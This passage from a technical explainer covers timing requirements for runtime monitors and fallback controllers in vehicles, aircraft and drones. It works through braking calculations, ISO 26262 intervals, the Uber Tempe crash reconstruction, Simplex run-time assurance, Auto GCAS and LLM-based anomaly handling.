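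False alarms also multiply when one operator watches many systems. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 commercial access points to language models every hour for more than four months, looking for unannounced changes. At 4,536 tests a day, a threshold of three standard deviations would produce about six false alarms daily if the scores were normally distributed. The researchers had no independent record of when the models had changed, so they set the threshold at 12 standard deviations above the running mean and added a minimum size of change. This makes the reported changes more credible, but smaller changes could be missed.

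## How much time there is before harm

Whether a detection delay of 2.1 or 3.5 seconds is short enough depends on how soon the anomaly would cause harm. A fail-safe response works only if

$$T_{detect} + T_{decide} + T_{respond} < T_{harm},$$

where $T_{detect}$ is the detection delay, $T_{decide}$ the time from the alarm to the choice of a response, $T_{respond}$ the time the response needs, and $T_{harm}$ the time to harm.

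How much of the third term counts against the original time to harm depends on the response. A valve that protects a tank must close before the tank would otherwise overflow, so its whole closing time counts. Braking starts to postpone the collision before the vehicle has stopped, so only part of the braking time counts.

### The van and the obstacle

Suppose the van is travelling at 15 metres per second and the anomaly begins 60 metres from a stationary obstacle. If nothing intervenes, the van hits it after four seconds. With 6 m/s² of braking, the van needs $15^2/(2 \times 6) = 18.75$ metres to stop. The brakes must therefore bite within the first 41.25 metres, which the van covers in 2.75 seconds. For a distance $d$, speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, the time available before braking must start is

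$$T_{available} = \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}.$$

The first term is the time to harm, and the second is the part of that time that braking uses up, here 1.25 seconds. The van takes 2.5 seconds to stop. If it brakes at the last safe moment, it comes to rest 5.25 seconds after onset, whereas without braking it would have hit the obstacle at four seconds. Requiring the van to be stationary before $t_H$ would therefore be safe but stricter than necessary.

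A detection delay of 2.1 seconds is short enough, leaving 0.65 seconds for the decision and for pressure to build in the brakes. If detection takes 3.5 seconds, the van is by then 7.5 metres from the obstacle and hits it at 11.6 metres per second, even with immediate full braking.

At 10 metres per second, about 5.2 seconds remain, which is enough for either delay. Slowing down leaves more time because the van needs less distance to stop and takes longer to cover the rest. Even a reduction to 13 metres per second (47 km/h) leaves just enough time for the 3.5-second delay. The maker could therefore choose the monitor with fewer false alarms and accept slightly longer trips. The time available also depends on the road. If rain cuts the deceleration to 4 m/s², the time available at 15 metres per second falls to about 2.1 seconds, and even the faster monitor uses all of it.

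### Fault-tolerant time interval and process safety time

The car industry expresses this limit as a fault-tolerant time interval. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines it as the minimum time from a fault in such a system to a possible hazardous event (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*). A safety mechanism must detect the fault and react within that interval.

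Unlike the time to harm, the interval starts with the fault, which may come before any anomalous behaviour, and ends with the hazardous event, which comes before any injury. For the tilted camera, it would run from when the bolt fails to when the van crosses the centre line in front of traffic.

Engineers then divide the interval among the steps. They might give 2.1 of the van's 2.75 seconds to detection, 0.2 to the decision and 0.3 to the brakes, and keep 0.15 in reserve. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires this division but gives very little guidance on how to do it.

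The interval is also hard to measure. Jones and colleagues write that car makers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, which a computer calculates from distance, relative speed, acceleration, visibility and similar factors. Engineers choose a threshold for each combination of malfunction, hazard, driving situation and type of harm, then measure how long the score takes to pass it after a fault. The shortest time for each hazard becomes its interval. This makes the measurement repeatable, but engineers still have to choose the thresholds, and the interval may be shorter on the road than in any of the tests.

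Chemical plants and refineries use a similar quantity called process safety time. This is the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event if the safety function does nothing. The safety function is usually a sensor, some logic and a valve or switch. The definition comes from *Process Safety Time* by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, and follows the standard IEC 61508-2.

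In practice, engineers often measure the available time from a point later than the original failure. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, counts from the trip point, the measured value at which the safety function acts, because nobody may know when the failure occurred. Suppose a tank overflows at a depth of 5 metres and a stuck valve is filling it at 1 centimetre a second. A trip point at 4.4 metres leaves 60 seconds to shut off the flow, and one at 4.2 metres leaves 80. Guidance from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2003), since replaced by a newer edition, places the trip point outside the normal operating range but short of the hazardous value, with an allowance for response time and measurement error. If the tank normally fills to 4.3 metres, a trip point at 4.2 metres would cause needless shutdowns.

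The times can be long compared with those for a vehicle. One case in the refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) has an estimated response time of 15 to 60 seconds. According to Dearden, a common rule of thumb still leaves a margin by limiting the response time to half the process safety time. He objects that this takes no account of the equipment or how long it will be in service. Over ten years, the rule allows for a response that slows by about 7 per cent a year, which is too much for an electrical switch and possibly too little for a valve in a dirty pipe. He would set the margin according to how much each part is likely to slow. A software monitor can slow suddenly if an update installs a larger network.

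### When the fault is a wrong judgement

Both intervals start from an event that is identifiable in principle, such as a broken part or a level that passes a trip point. A wrong judgement by a learned component may have no such event. If the van's network mistakes a parked trailer for open road, the failure could date from the first wrong estimate, from when the trailer came into view, or from when the maker left trailers out of the training data. The first wrong estimate is the most useful starting point, but engineers usually find it only afterwards, when they label the recordings by hand.

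The end of the interval is just as hard to determine, because it depends on the scene. The same wrong estimate may be harmless for minutes on an empty road but cause an injury within a second beside a crossing. ISO 26262 uses the minimum interval, which may be close to zero for a learned component. For example, a network can fail to recognise a person who is already nearer than the van's stopping distance, in which case no monitor could respond in time.

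It therefore seems better to calculate the time available continuously, from the current speed and surroundings, and to keep the speed low enough to allow for the monitor's known delay. The van can't take the clear distance ahead from the network whose judgement is in doubt, but it could use the stretch of road that the radar independently confirms is clear. With 60 clear metres and a 3.5-second delay, the van would limit itself to 13 metres per second. If a bend cut the clear stretch to 30 metres, the limit would be about 7 metres per second.

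### Why an average delay is not enough

The detection delays of 2.1 and 3.5 seconds are averages, and a monitor whose average delay fits can still be late in a large share of cases. Safety depends on the probability of missing the deadline, so the requirement should be

$$P\bigl(T_{detect} + T_{decide} + T_{start} > T_{available}\bigr) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $T_{start}$ is the time between the decision and the start of braking, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable probability of being late.

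The van's delays vary because the sum in the CUSUM test rises unevenly. After the camera tilts, the sum rises by half a unit per reading on average, but random variation with a standard deviation of one unit also moves it up or down each time. Treating the sum as a random walk gives the following approximate results.

| Speed | Time available | Late alarms, 2.1-second average | Late alarms, 3.5-second average |
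|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 2.75 seconds | 20% | 73% |
| 10 m/s | 5.2 seconds | 0.7% | 9% |

These figures are optimistic in some respects, since they assume independent readings, an instant decision and brakes that work immediately. Even so, at 15 metres per second the faster monitor is late one time in five, though its average delay is well within the limit. To be late less than once in 1,000 times, it needs about 6.4 seconds, three times its average delay. The van would have to slow to 8.4 metres per second, or 30 km/h, to allow that much time.

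How small $\varepsilon$ should be depends on how often the anomaly occurs. If the van meets one such hazard in 10,000 hours, a one-in-five chance of responding late means one late response in 50,000 hours of driving. A one-in-1,000 chance means one in 10 million hours.

Engineers can divide $\varepsilon$ among the steps, just as they divide the time. Suppose each of three steps has a time limit, the limits add up to the time available, and each step exceeds its limit with probability at most $\varepsilon/3$. The response can be late only if at least one step exceeds its limit, so the probability of a late response is at most $\varepsilon$. This holds even if the steps tend to be slow at the same time, which is likely when a crowded scene gives every program on the computer more work. Adding up average times does not give this guarantee.

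### Old observations, queues and rare slow responses

All these delays apply to a monitor that works on current data. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, points out that a robot and its surroundings keep changing while the robot senses and computes. A target position that was correct when the camera recorded it may be out of date when the robot's arm moves. If the van is travelling at 15 metres per second, an image that is 0.2 seconds old places it 3 metres behind its true position.

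The survey gives the example of a gripper that closes without holding the cup. The position estimate may have been stale, the grasp may have been a poor choice, or the arm may have moved too late. Engineers cannot tell which of these happened from the missed grasp alone, so they need records from each component. Each reading sent to a monitor therefore needs a timestamp from when the sensor took it, because it may arrive much later.

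Gao and colleagues add that the physical process determines how fast a response must be. A robot can take its time planning which cup to wash, but must correct a slipping grip quickly. Some robots save time by carrying out one set of movements while they compute the next. They need a good rule for when a new observation should replace the plan in progress, or they may act on outdated information.

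Observations can get much older while they wait in a queue. Suppose the van's camera delivers an image every 0.1 seconds and a monitor needs 0.17 seconds to process each one. If the monitor handles the images in order, it falls further behind with each one. After ten seconds of driving, it is working on an image more than four seconds old, so it would miss the van's deadline whatever the image showed. The usual remedy is to discard the backlog and always take the newest image. The monitor then processes only about half the images, but its results are based on recent ones.

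A program can also be slow only occasionally. If it selects a response in 0.05 seconds 99 times out of 100 and takes 1.5 seconds the other time, its average is 0.065 seconds. The van has 0.65 seconds left after a typical detection, so one response in 100 comes too late despite the low average. A separate timer, known as a watchdog, can start the fallback when a result doesn't arrive on time, but the engineers must count the wait for the timer as part of the delay.

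### Counting reaction time against the monitor

Most tests of monitors count an alarm as a success even if it comes a tenth of a second before the failure. In *MARMOT*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) also tested what happens when the alarm has to come earlier.

Their monitor, MarMot, changes each camera image in a way that should have a known effect on the steering, then runs the driving network again on the changed image. If it mirrors the image, for example, a steering angle of 10 degrees left should become 10 degrees right. The uncertainty score is the gap between the expected and actual answers,

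$$u = \lvert -s_{original} - s_{mirrored} \rvert,$$

where $s$ is the steering angle. If the network answers 10 degrees left for the original and 4 degrees right for the mirror image, the score is 6. The other four changes, which should leave the steering almost the same, are lower brightness, altered contrast, added noise and blur. The monitor needs no correct answer and no access to the inside of the network. It will miss an error that is consistent between the two images, such as ignoring an obstacle in both.

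The researchers smoothed the score over ten images and set the threshold 10 per cent above the highest score in seven healthy laps. They tested the monitor on recordings from a driving simulator and from a small rover, which drove at up to 0.4 metres per second around two circuits marked with tape. Some failures came from disturbed images or surroundings, such as fog, a torch beam or covered lines. Others came from networks that the researchers had trained with wrong labels, noisy images or an unsuitable learning rate. The table gives the share of failures that each monitor flagged before the vehicle left its lane, with separate results for each rover circuit.

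| Monitor | Rover, filtered images | Rover, changed surroundings | Rover, faulty networks | Simulator, weather and darkness | Simulator, faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirror image | 35% / 65% | 44% / 56% | 100% / 100% | 54% | 43% |
| MarMot, contrast | 6% / 4% | 22% / 33% | 77% / 77% | 17% | 88% |
| Variational autoencoder | 9% / 10% | 10% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 100% | 79% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 31% / 37% | 11% / 11% | 53% / 33% | 26% | 22% |

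The ranking of methods depends heavily on the dataset. Mirroring was the best method on the rover, but in the simulator it caught fewer than half the failures from faulty networks. An autoencoder, which scores how badly it rebuilds an image, caught almost nothing on the rover but every weather failure in the simulator. A maker could not safely choose a monitor for the van from either set of results alone.

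The latency test counted an alarm only if it came at least a set number of images before the vehicle left its lane. On the rover, requiring one or two seconds of warning sharply reduced every monitor's performance on disturbed images and surroundings. For faulty networks, MarMot's performance hardly changed even when four seconds were required, while most of the other monitors declined steadily. In the simulator, most monitors kept much of their performance at four seconds, though in bad weather several declined faster than the autoencoder once the required warning passed about two seconds.

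These differences partly reflect the time available. After a disturbance, the rover left its lane within about seven seconds on one circuit and five on the other. With a faulty network it took about 40 and 20 seconds, so even a slow monitor had time to react. In the simulator, the bad weather was present from the start, so a long warning in those tests may mean only that the monitor can detect fog or a poor network, not that it can predict when the vehicle will leave the lane.

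Mirroring gave early alarms, but it also raised many unnecessary ones. On the first circuit, it raised an alarm on 53 per cent of the laps that a milder faulty network completed without leaving the lane, and on half the laps with harmless image filters. Ayerdi and colleagues suggest that better thresholds could reduce these alarms, since mirroring's score separated harmful faulty networks from harmless ones better than any other monitor's did.

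Computing time was another constraint, because images arrived every 0.1 seconds. Most of the monitors finished within that time on the rover's computer, but MarMot's noise test took 0.169 seconds, long enough for images to queue up.

Later studies of other monitors, such as Sharifi and colleagues' forecasters and De Negri and colleagues' probes, also found that a more accurate monitor does not always give more warning time.

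### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 20 metres per second (45 mph) with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

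| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the driving system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 19.8 m/s | Radar detected the woman; the system classified her as a vehicle outside its path |
| 5.2 | 19.9 m/s | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected an unknown object; the system assumed it was stationary |
| 4.2 | 20.0 m/s | Reclassified her as a vehicle, still stationary |
| 3.9 | 20.0 m/s | Predicted that this vehicle would continue along the next lane |
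| 3.8 to 2.7 | 20.0 m/s | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 19.9 m/s | Reclassified her as a stationary bicycle |
| 2.5 | 19.9 m/s | Predicted that the bicycle would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 19.6 m/s | Changed to an unknown object partly in its lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 19.3 m/s | Changed back to a bicycle, now fully in its path; recognised an emergency and began to suppress braking |
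| 0.2 | 18.1 m/s | Ended the suppression, planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | 17.4 m/s | The operator took the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the system took 4.4 seconds to recognise that she was in its path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. Without that record, it often treated her as stationary. Its predictions also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A monitor that accumulates evidence would have the same weakness if every change of label reset its total to zero.

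Uber's engineers deliberately added the second delay because they feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this pause began. If it still could not avoid the collision within those limits after the pause, it slowed gently and sounded an alert. It would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

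By a rough calculation, braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², so the vehicle needed about 42 metres to stop and had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact. That left the system about 3.4 seconds after it first detected the woman. It used 4.4, so it was already a second late when the suppression began. If it had braked then, within its limits, it would still have hit her at about 15 m/s. Immediate braking at the full 7 m/s² would have reduced that to about 8 m/s. Braking earlier could also have helped without a full stop, because a slower vehicle would have given her more time to cross.

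Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the vehicle drove itself. This was partly to keep the two systems' radars from interfering with each other and the brakes from receiving conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. In these simulations, its system braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided the collision in 17 cases and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

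The human operator was supposed to compensate for the driving system's limitations. She looked down towards her phone six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But when a design relies on one person and the alert comes only 0.2 seconds before impact, that person has almost no time to respond.

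After the crash, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber removed the one-second suppression, let the system brake even when it could not prevent a collision, and raised the limit on how fast braking could build up, from 5 to 20 m/s³. It also made the system keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the time of the original impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

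The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A fault-tolerant time interval that starts when a component fails would therefore never have begun, even though the system's judgement was wrong for more than four seconds.

### Testing whether the response is on time

Engineers can test timeliness by fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault at a recorded moment and timing what follows. For the van, they could rotate the camera image in software while it approaches a dummy obstacle on a test track. Ayerdi and colleagues similarly switched on an image filter 20 seconds into a run. A wrong judgement is harder to inject realistically. Engineers can instead use a deliberately mistrained network or replay scenes that misled the real one, though a replay cannot show what would have happened on the road if the van had braked.

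Response time has to be measured from the injected fault until the van measurably slows down. Adding up each component's advertised response time leaves out queues, communication delays and the time the brakes take to work. The test also needs synchronised clocks and the van's own computer running its normal load. Investigators could not tell from the Tempe records whether the planned slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel, because of a slight communication delay.

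The engineers should vary the speed, the road surface and the computing load, and inject faults at random moments. They should also record every delay instead of only the average. Suppose they run $n$ independent trials and none is late. If the true probability of a late response were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 1,000, they need

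$$(1 - 0.001)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

About 3,000 trials without a late response are enough to support a claim that at most 1 response in 1,000 is late, while 100 such trials support only a claim of at most about 3 per cent. If one of the 3,000 responses were late, the trials would no longer support the claim. A test plan that allows for one late response needs about 4,740 trials from the start. A claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a late response. At a minute each, 3,000 trials would take 50 hours on a test track, so engineers are likely to run many of them in simulation and use the track to check that the simulated delays are realistic.

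The trials must also be independent and resemble real operation. Replaying one recording 3,000 times mostly repeats the same test, and 3,000 trials on dry roads provide little evidence about performance in rain. For learned components, the hardest requirement to meet is that the injected faults resemble the mistakes the network will make in operation, because the calculation covers only the mix of faults in the test.

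Response times can also change after the test. Dearden recommends measuring them again during routine tests of a plant's safety equipment and comparing the results with the slowest times the design allows. The van's maker could log computing times on every trip and repeat the fault injection with each new version. If the network keeps learning on the road, there is no fixed version to test 3,000 times. Its computing time may stay the same, but a tilted camera can come to cause a larger or smaller error, which changes the detection delay.

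## Switching to a fallback while it still works

From 15 metres per second, the van's fallback needs 18.75 metres to stop. If the fallback takes control when the van is 15 metres from an obstacle, the van crashes even if every part of the fallback works perfectly. Engineers therefore have to work out which situations the fallback can handle, and make sure it takes control while the van is still in one of them.

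### The Simplex design and run-time assurance

The classic arrangement is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A high-performance controller (here, the neural network) drives the van, while a fallback simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly stays on standby. A monitor tracks the van's state (its position, speed and similar quantities), and a switching rule determines when the fallback takes over.

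Simplex is one form of run-time assurance, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in their tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). In another form, a filter changes the main controller's command only as much as safety requires. If the controller commands 15 metres per second where 13 is the safe maximum, the filter lowers the speed to 13 and leaves the steering unchanged.

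Both forms separate safety from performance. The safety argument covers the fallback, the monitor and the rule, and it holds whatever commands the network issues. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore need not repeat the verification when the main controller changes, which suits a van that learns. They also caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with run-time assurance.

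A Simplex monitor uses only the van's position and speed, so it can switch to the fallback without first detecting that the network is wrong. The 2.1 seconds that the CUSUM test takes to detect a tilted camera therefore do not delay the switch. This is a large advantage, but it depends on a trustworthy measurement of the van's position and speed.

### The recoverable set and the switching rule

A van that has not hit anything is not necessarily safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has broken no safety rule yet, but no controller can save it. The states that matter are those in the recoverable set, from which the fallback can still reach a safe state. If the fallback brakes at deceleration $a$, the recoverable set for a van at speed $v$ and distance $d$ from a stationary obstacle is

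$$R = \left\{(d, v) : d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}\right\}.$$

While the van brakes, $d$ and $v^2/(2a)$ shrink at the same rate, so a van that starts inside $R$ stays inside it until it stops. Control engineers call this property forward invariance. $R$ depends on the fallback as well as on the road. Stronger brakes enlarge $R$, and a fallback that can also steer around the obstacle has a different recoverable set.

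The fallback must take over before the van leaves $R$, but a switch takes time. Suppose the monitor makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and 0.3 seconds pass between a decision to switch and the moment the brakes bite. If the monitor lets the network continue now, its next decision cannot take effect for 0.4 seconds. Call this time $\tau$. The rule is then to switch if

$$\text{Reach}_{\tau}(x) \not\subseteq R,$$

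where $\text{Reach}_{\tau}(x)$ contains every state that the van could enter from its present state $x$ within the next $\tau$ seconds. In other words, the monitor switches if the van could leave the recoverable set before the next decision takes effect. The previous check has already covered the 0.3 seconds that the present decision needs.

Under this rule, the switching point depends on what the network could do as well as what it is doing. At 15 metres per second the van covers 6 metres in 0.4 seconds, so if it cannot go any faster, it must switch to the fallback 24.75 metres from the obstacle. If the network could accelerate at 3 m/s², the van might reach 16.2 metres per second in that time and would have to switch at 28.1 metres. A speed limiter outside the network's control therefore lets the van drive normally for longer.

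Longer delays have a much larger effect. The table assumes a limiter at 15 metres per second and braking at 6 m/s².

| Delay $\tau$ | Switching distance at 15 m/s | Highest speed with 30 clear metres | Time per kilometre at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | 24.75 m | 15 m/s | 67 seconds |
| 1 second | 33.75 m | 13.9 m/s | 72 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 48.75 m | 10.5 m/s | 96 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 78.75 m | 6.6 m/s | 152 seconds |

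With a four-second delay, the van has to brake for anything stationary within 79 metres, although the network would usually have slowed the van anyway. The van could instead drive so slowly that the rule seldom applies, but on a street with 30 clear metres this more than doubles the journey time.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis identifies the states a system can enter. Engineers start from a state, apply every permitted command and every expected disturbance, such as wind or a slope, and record where the system could end up. They can also work backwards from the failures, as Gupta and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft.

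For one van and one obstacle, a short formula gives the answer. For most systems, engineers need a computer, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables. The taxiing study needed about a million grid points for three variables, so six variables at the same spacing would need about a trillion. The monitor can avoid computing the full set by simulating the fallback from the state the system is about to enter and checking whether that single manoeuvre ends safely. Hobbs and colleagues call this the implicit approach, and note that computers have only recently become fast enough to do such calculations during operation for complicated systems.

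Both approaches depend on a model of how the system moves. If rain cuts the van's braking from 6 to 4 m/s², a monitor still set to 6 will switch 24.75 metres from the obstacle. The van then has 18.75 metres left when the brakes take effect, but it needs 28.1, so it hits the obstacle at 8.7 m/s. The proof that the van would stop holds only if it can brake at 6 m/s². Engineers can guard against this by using the worst value in a range of braking values, but then the van switches at 34.1 metres on dry roads as well.

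### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best field evidence for late switching comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters since 2014. It takes control when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The main controller is a human pilot, who may have fainted under high acceleration or lost track of which way is up.

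The system uses satellite positioning and a digital map of the terrain to predict the path of an automatic recovery. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the recovery begins the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about five times the acceleration of gravity. The system uses the implicit approach and switches almost at the edge of the recoverable set.

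Auto GCAS deliberately acts late, because fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and stepping in early would spoil manoeuvres that were going to end well. It is natural to call a recovery a nuisance if an alert pilot would not have needed it. Air Combat Command describes the system as acting only at the "impending certainty" of a collision, by which point few pilots in control of their aircraft would still be diving. Auto GCAS waits only while the recovery can still work, unlike Uber's system, which suppressed braking for one second even if the vehicle could no longer stop in time afterwards.

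Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the acceleration of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover, and cockpit warnings sounded, but he was unconscious and could not respond. At about the time of the third call, the system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

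The official count of saves has grown slowly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* lists 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, the latest in July 2020. A later page from the laboratory, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. A Lockheed Martin executive quoted in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives figures of 12 aircraft and at least 13 pilots, but her company makes the system. After the fourth save, Air Combat Command reported an early projection that the system would save 10 lives and upward of 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of the whole F-16 fleet.

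These are strong results, because each save is an aircraft that was about to hit the ground. However, a count of saves does not show how often the system intervened unnecessarily. Nor can the saves alone confirm the laboratory's estimate that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that testers completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours before the system entered service. The US Navy will begin installing it on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

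The evidence applies only partly to learned systems. Auto GCAS shows that a simple fallback can protect against a controller that nobody can verify, in this case the pilot. But the aircraft gets its position from satellites, and the terrain is fixed. A vehicle that relies on a neural network to find the road may have no trustworthy measurement to compare with its recoverable set.

### When the learned component supplies the measurements

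If the van's position comes from the network, a wrong estimate can hide that the van is leaving the recoverable set, so the switching rule also needs an anomaly score. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) combines the two.

The method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first step, then plans again from the new position. Here the controller makes two plans each time. The normal plan pursues the task using the network's estimate of the state. The fallback plan leads to safe states that the robot can hold without the network, such as standing still on a runway.

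The robot may use only a fallback measurement to carry out the fallback plan. This measurement comes from sensors outside the learned component. In the paper's simulations of a taxiing aircraft, it is the aircraft's speed from its internal sensors. The researchers assume this measurement stays accurate for the whole run, whatever happens to the network.

They also choose a limit on how wrong the network's estimate may normally be. The fallback plan must work from every position within that limit and under every expected disturbance. A generous limit makes the robot drive cautiously all the time, because it must allow for larger errors, while a tight limit lets it drive more freely but triggers the fallback more often.

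Both plans begin with the same command. If there is no alarm at the next step, the robot makes two new plans. If there is an alarm, it discards the suspect new estimate and continues with the fallback plan from the previous step. Because it already calculated that plan from the last estimate it trusted, it needs no new calculation at the moment of failure.

This works only if the alarm comes no later than the first estimate outside the limit. If it comes later, the stored plan also starts from a wrong position. A CUSUM test that gathers evidence for two seconds would be too slow unless the limit were tight enough to count the first small errors.

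The researchers therefore set the alarm threshold from examples of failure. They record runs in which they know the true state, and in each run with a failure they note the anomaly score at the moment the error first exceeds the limit. If the acceptable share of missed failures is $\delta = 0.1$, the threshold lies low enough that about nine in ten of these scores exceed it. In a new run, the probability that the robot stays within its safety limits throughout is then at least

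$$1 - \delta - \frac{1}{|A| + 1} - \text{TV}.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of failures on record, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distribution of failures in service differs from that of failures on record. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions are the same, to 1.

The guarantee holds even with a poor anomaly score, which only leads to more false alarms. But for $\delta = 0.1$ the monitor needs at least ten recorded failures to do better than raise the alarm constantly, and for one missed failure in 1,000 it needs at least 1,000. The last term is the main weakness, because TV is large if the van meets a kind of failure that is missing from the records, and nobody can calculate how large without further assumptions. Retraining the network can also change how it fails and make the records outdated.

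### Taxiing in the rain and crossing a road

The main test used a flight simulator. From 40,000 training images, all taken on clear mornings, the network had learned to locate the aircraft on the runway. The weather could turn to rain or snow partway through a test run. An estimate counted as faulty if it was wrong by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The anomaly score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

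After 100 calibration runs, the researchers tested the monitor on 900 new ones. The share of missed failures stayed below the guaranteed limit at every setting. The monitor almost never stopped an aircraft whose estimates were still good, even when the permitted share of missed failures was only 5 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80 per cent of those the monitor stopped would otherwise have done so. The other stops were unnecessary, since a faulty estimate does not always lead to an accident. These results support the method, but the conditions were favourable because the test runs had the same mix of weather as the calibration runs.

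A robot must prepare its fallback before the alarm, as a test with a simulated drone shows. The drone used vision to find its position and had to cross a road where landing was unsafe. The fallback-safe controller first kept a landing site on the near side within reach and slowed the drone down, then crossed only when it had a plan that reached the far side. A simpler controller looked for a landing site only after vision had failed, and the drone crash-landed on the road. The researchers gave the fallback-safe controller a perfect monitor, so the test did not measure how well failures can be detected.

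The method cannot return to normal operation after an alarm. This is acceptable for an occasional stop on a runway but would be a problem if a delivery drone abandoned its flight for every odd object on the ground.

### AESOP and the slow judge

A drone can quickly detect that a landing site looks unusual, but deciding whether the unusual object is burning debris or a harmless keyboard can take longer than the control loop allows. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, which uses a fast check for the first task and a slower one for the second.

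For the fast check, an object detector describes the camera image in words. A small language model then converts the words into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. If the embedding is unlike any from the drone's normal flights, the monitor raises an alarm. This check runs about 20 times a second on the drone's own computer.

An alarm starts the slow check, in which a larger language model receives the description and a list of available fallbacks. Its answer is either to continue or to use a particular fallback.

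Meanwhile, the drone must still be able to reach every fallback site on the list. The controller plans a path to each site and requires these paths to be identical for the first $K$ steps, where $K$ is the largest number of steps the slow model may need. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part, usually slowing down, and can still take any of the branches when the answer arrives.

The van could do the same. Suppose it is travelling at 15 metres per second, 50 metres from the entrance to a lay-by that it must enter at 5 metres per second or less, and the slow model takes three seconds. If the van keeps its speed, it covers 45 metres in that time and has 5 metres left to slow down, but it needs 16.7. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² while it waits, it covers 36 metres and slows to 9 metres per second. It then needs only 4.7 of the remaining 14 metres to slow down, so it can still turn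 into the lay-by, or drive on if the model detects nothing wrong. The van loses some speed after an alarm, but it does not have to drive slowly the rest of the time.

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the slow model answers within $K$ steps, the drone reaches the chosen site by a fixed deadline and breaks no safety limit on the way. The proof assumes an accurate model of the drone's motion. They then simulated 500 flights in which a hazard appeared at a random moment, allowing the slow model up to 1.5 seconds to answer.

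| Controller | What it does while the slow model works | Reached the chosen landing site |
|---|---|---|
| Simple planner | Continues the task and plans a fallback afterwards | 15% |
| Fallback-safe MPC | Continues the task with some fallback always within reach | 23% |
| AESOP | Follows the shared part of all the fallback plans | 100% |

The second controller failed because the reachable landing sites changed during the wait. By the time the model chose a site, the drone had often flown past the point from which it could land there. This is a fair test of the effect of ignoring the delay, but not of the 2023 method as designed, since that method starts its fallback at the alarm without waiting.

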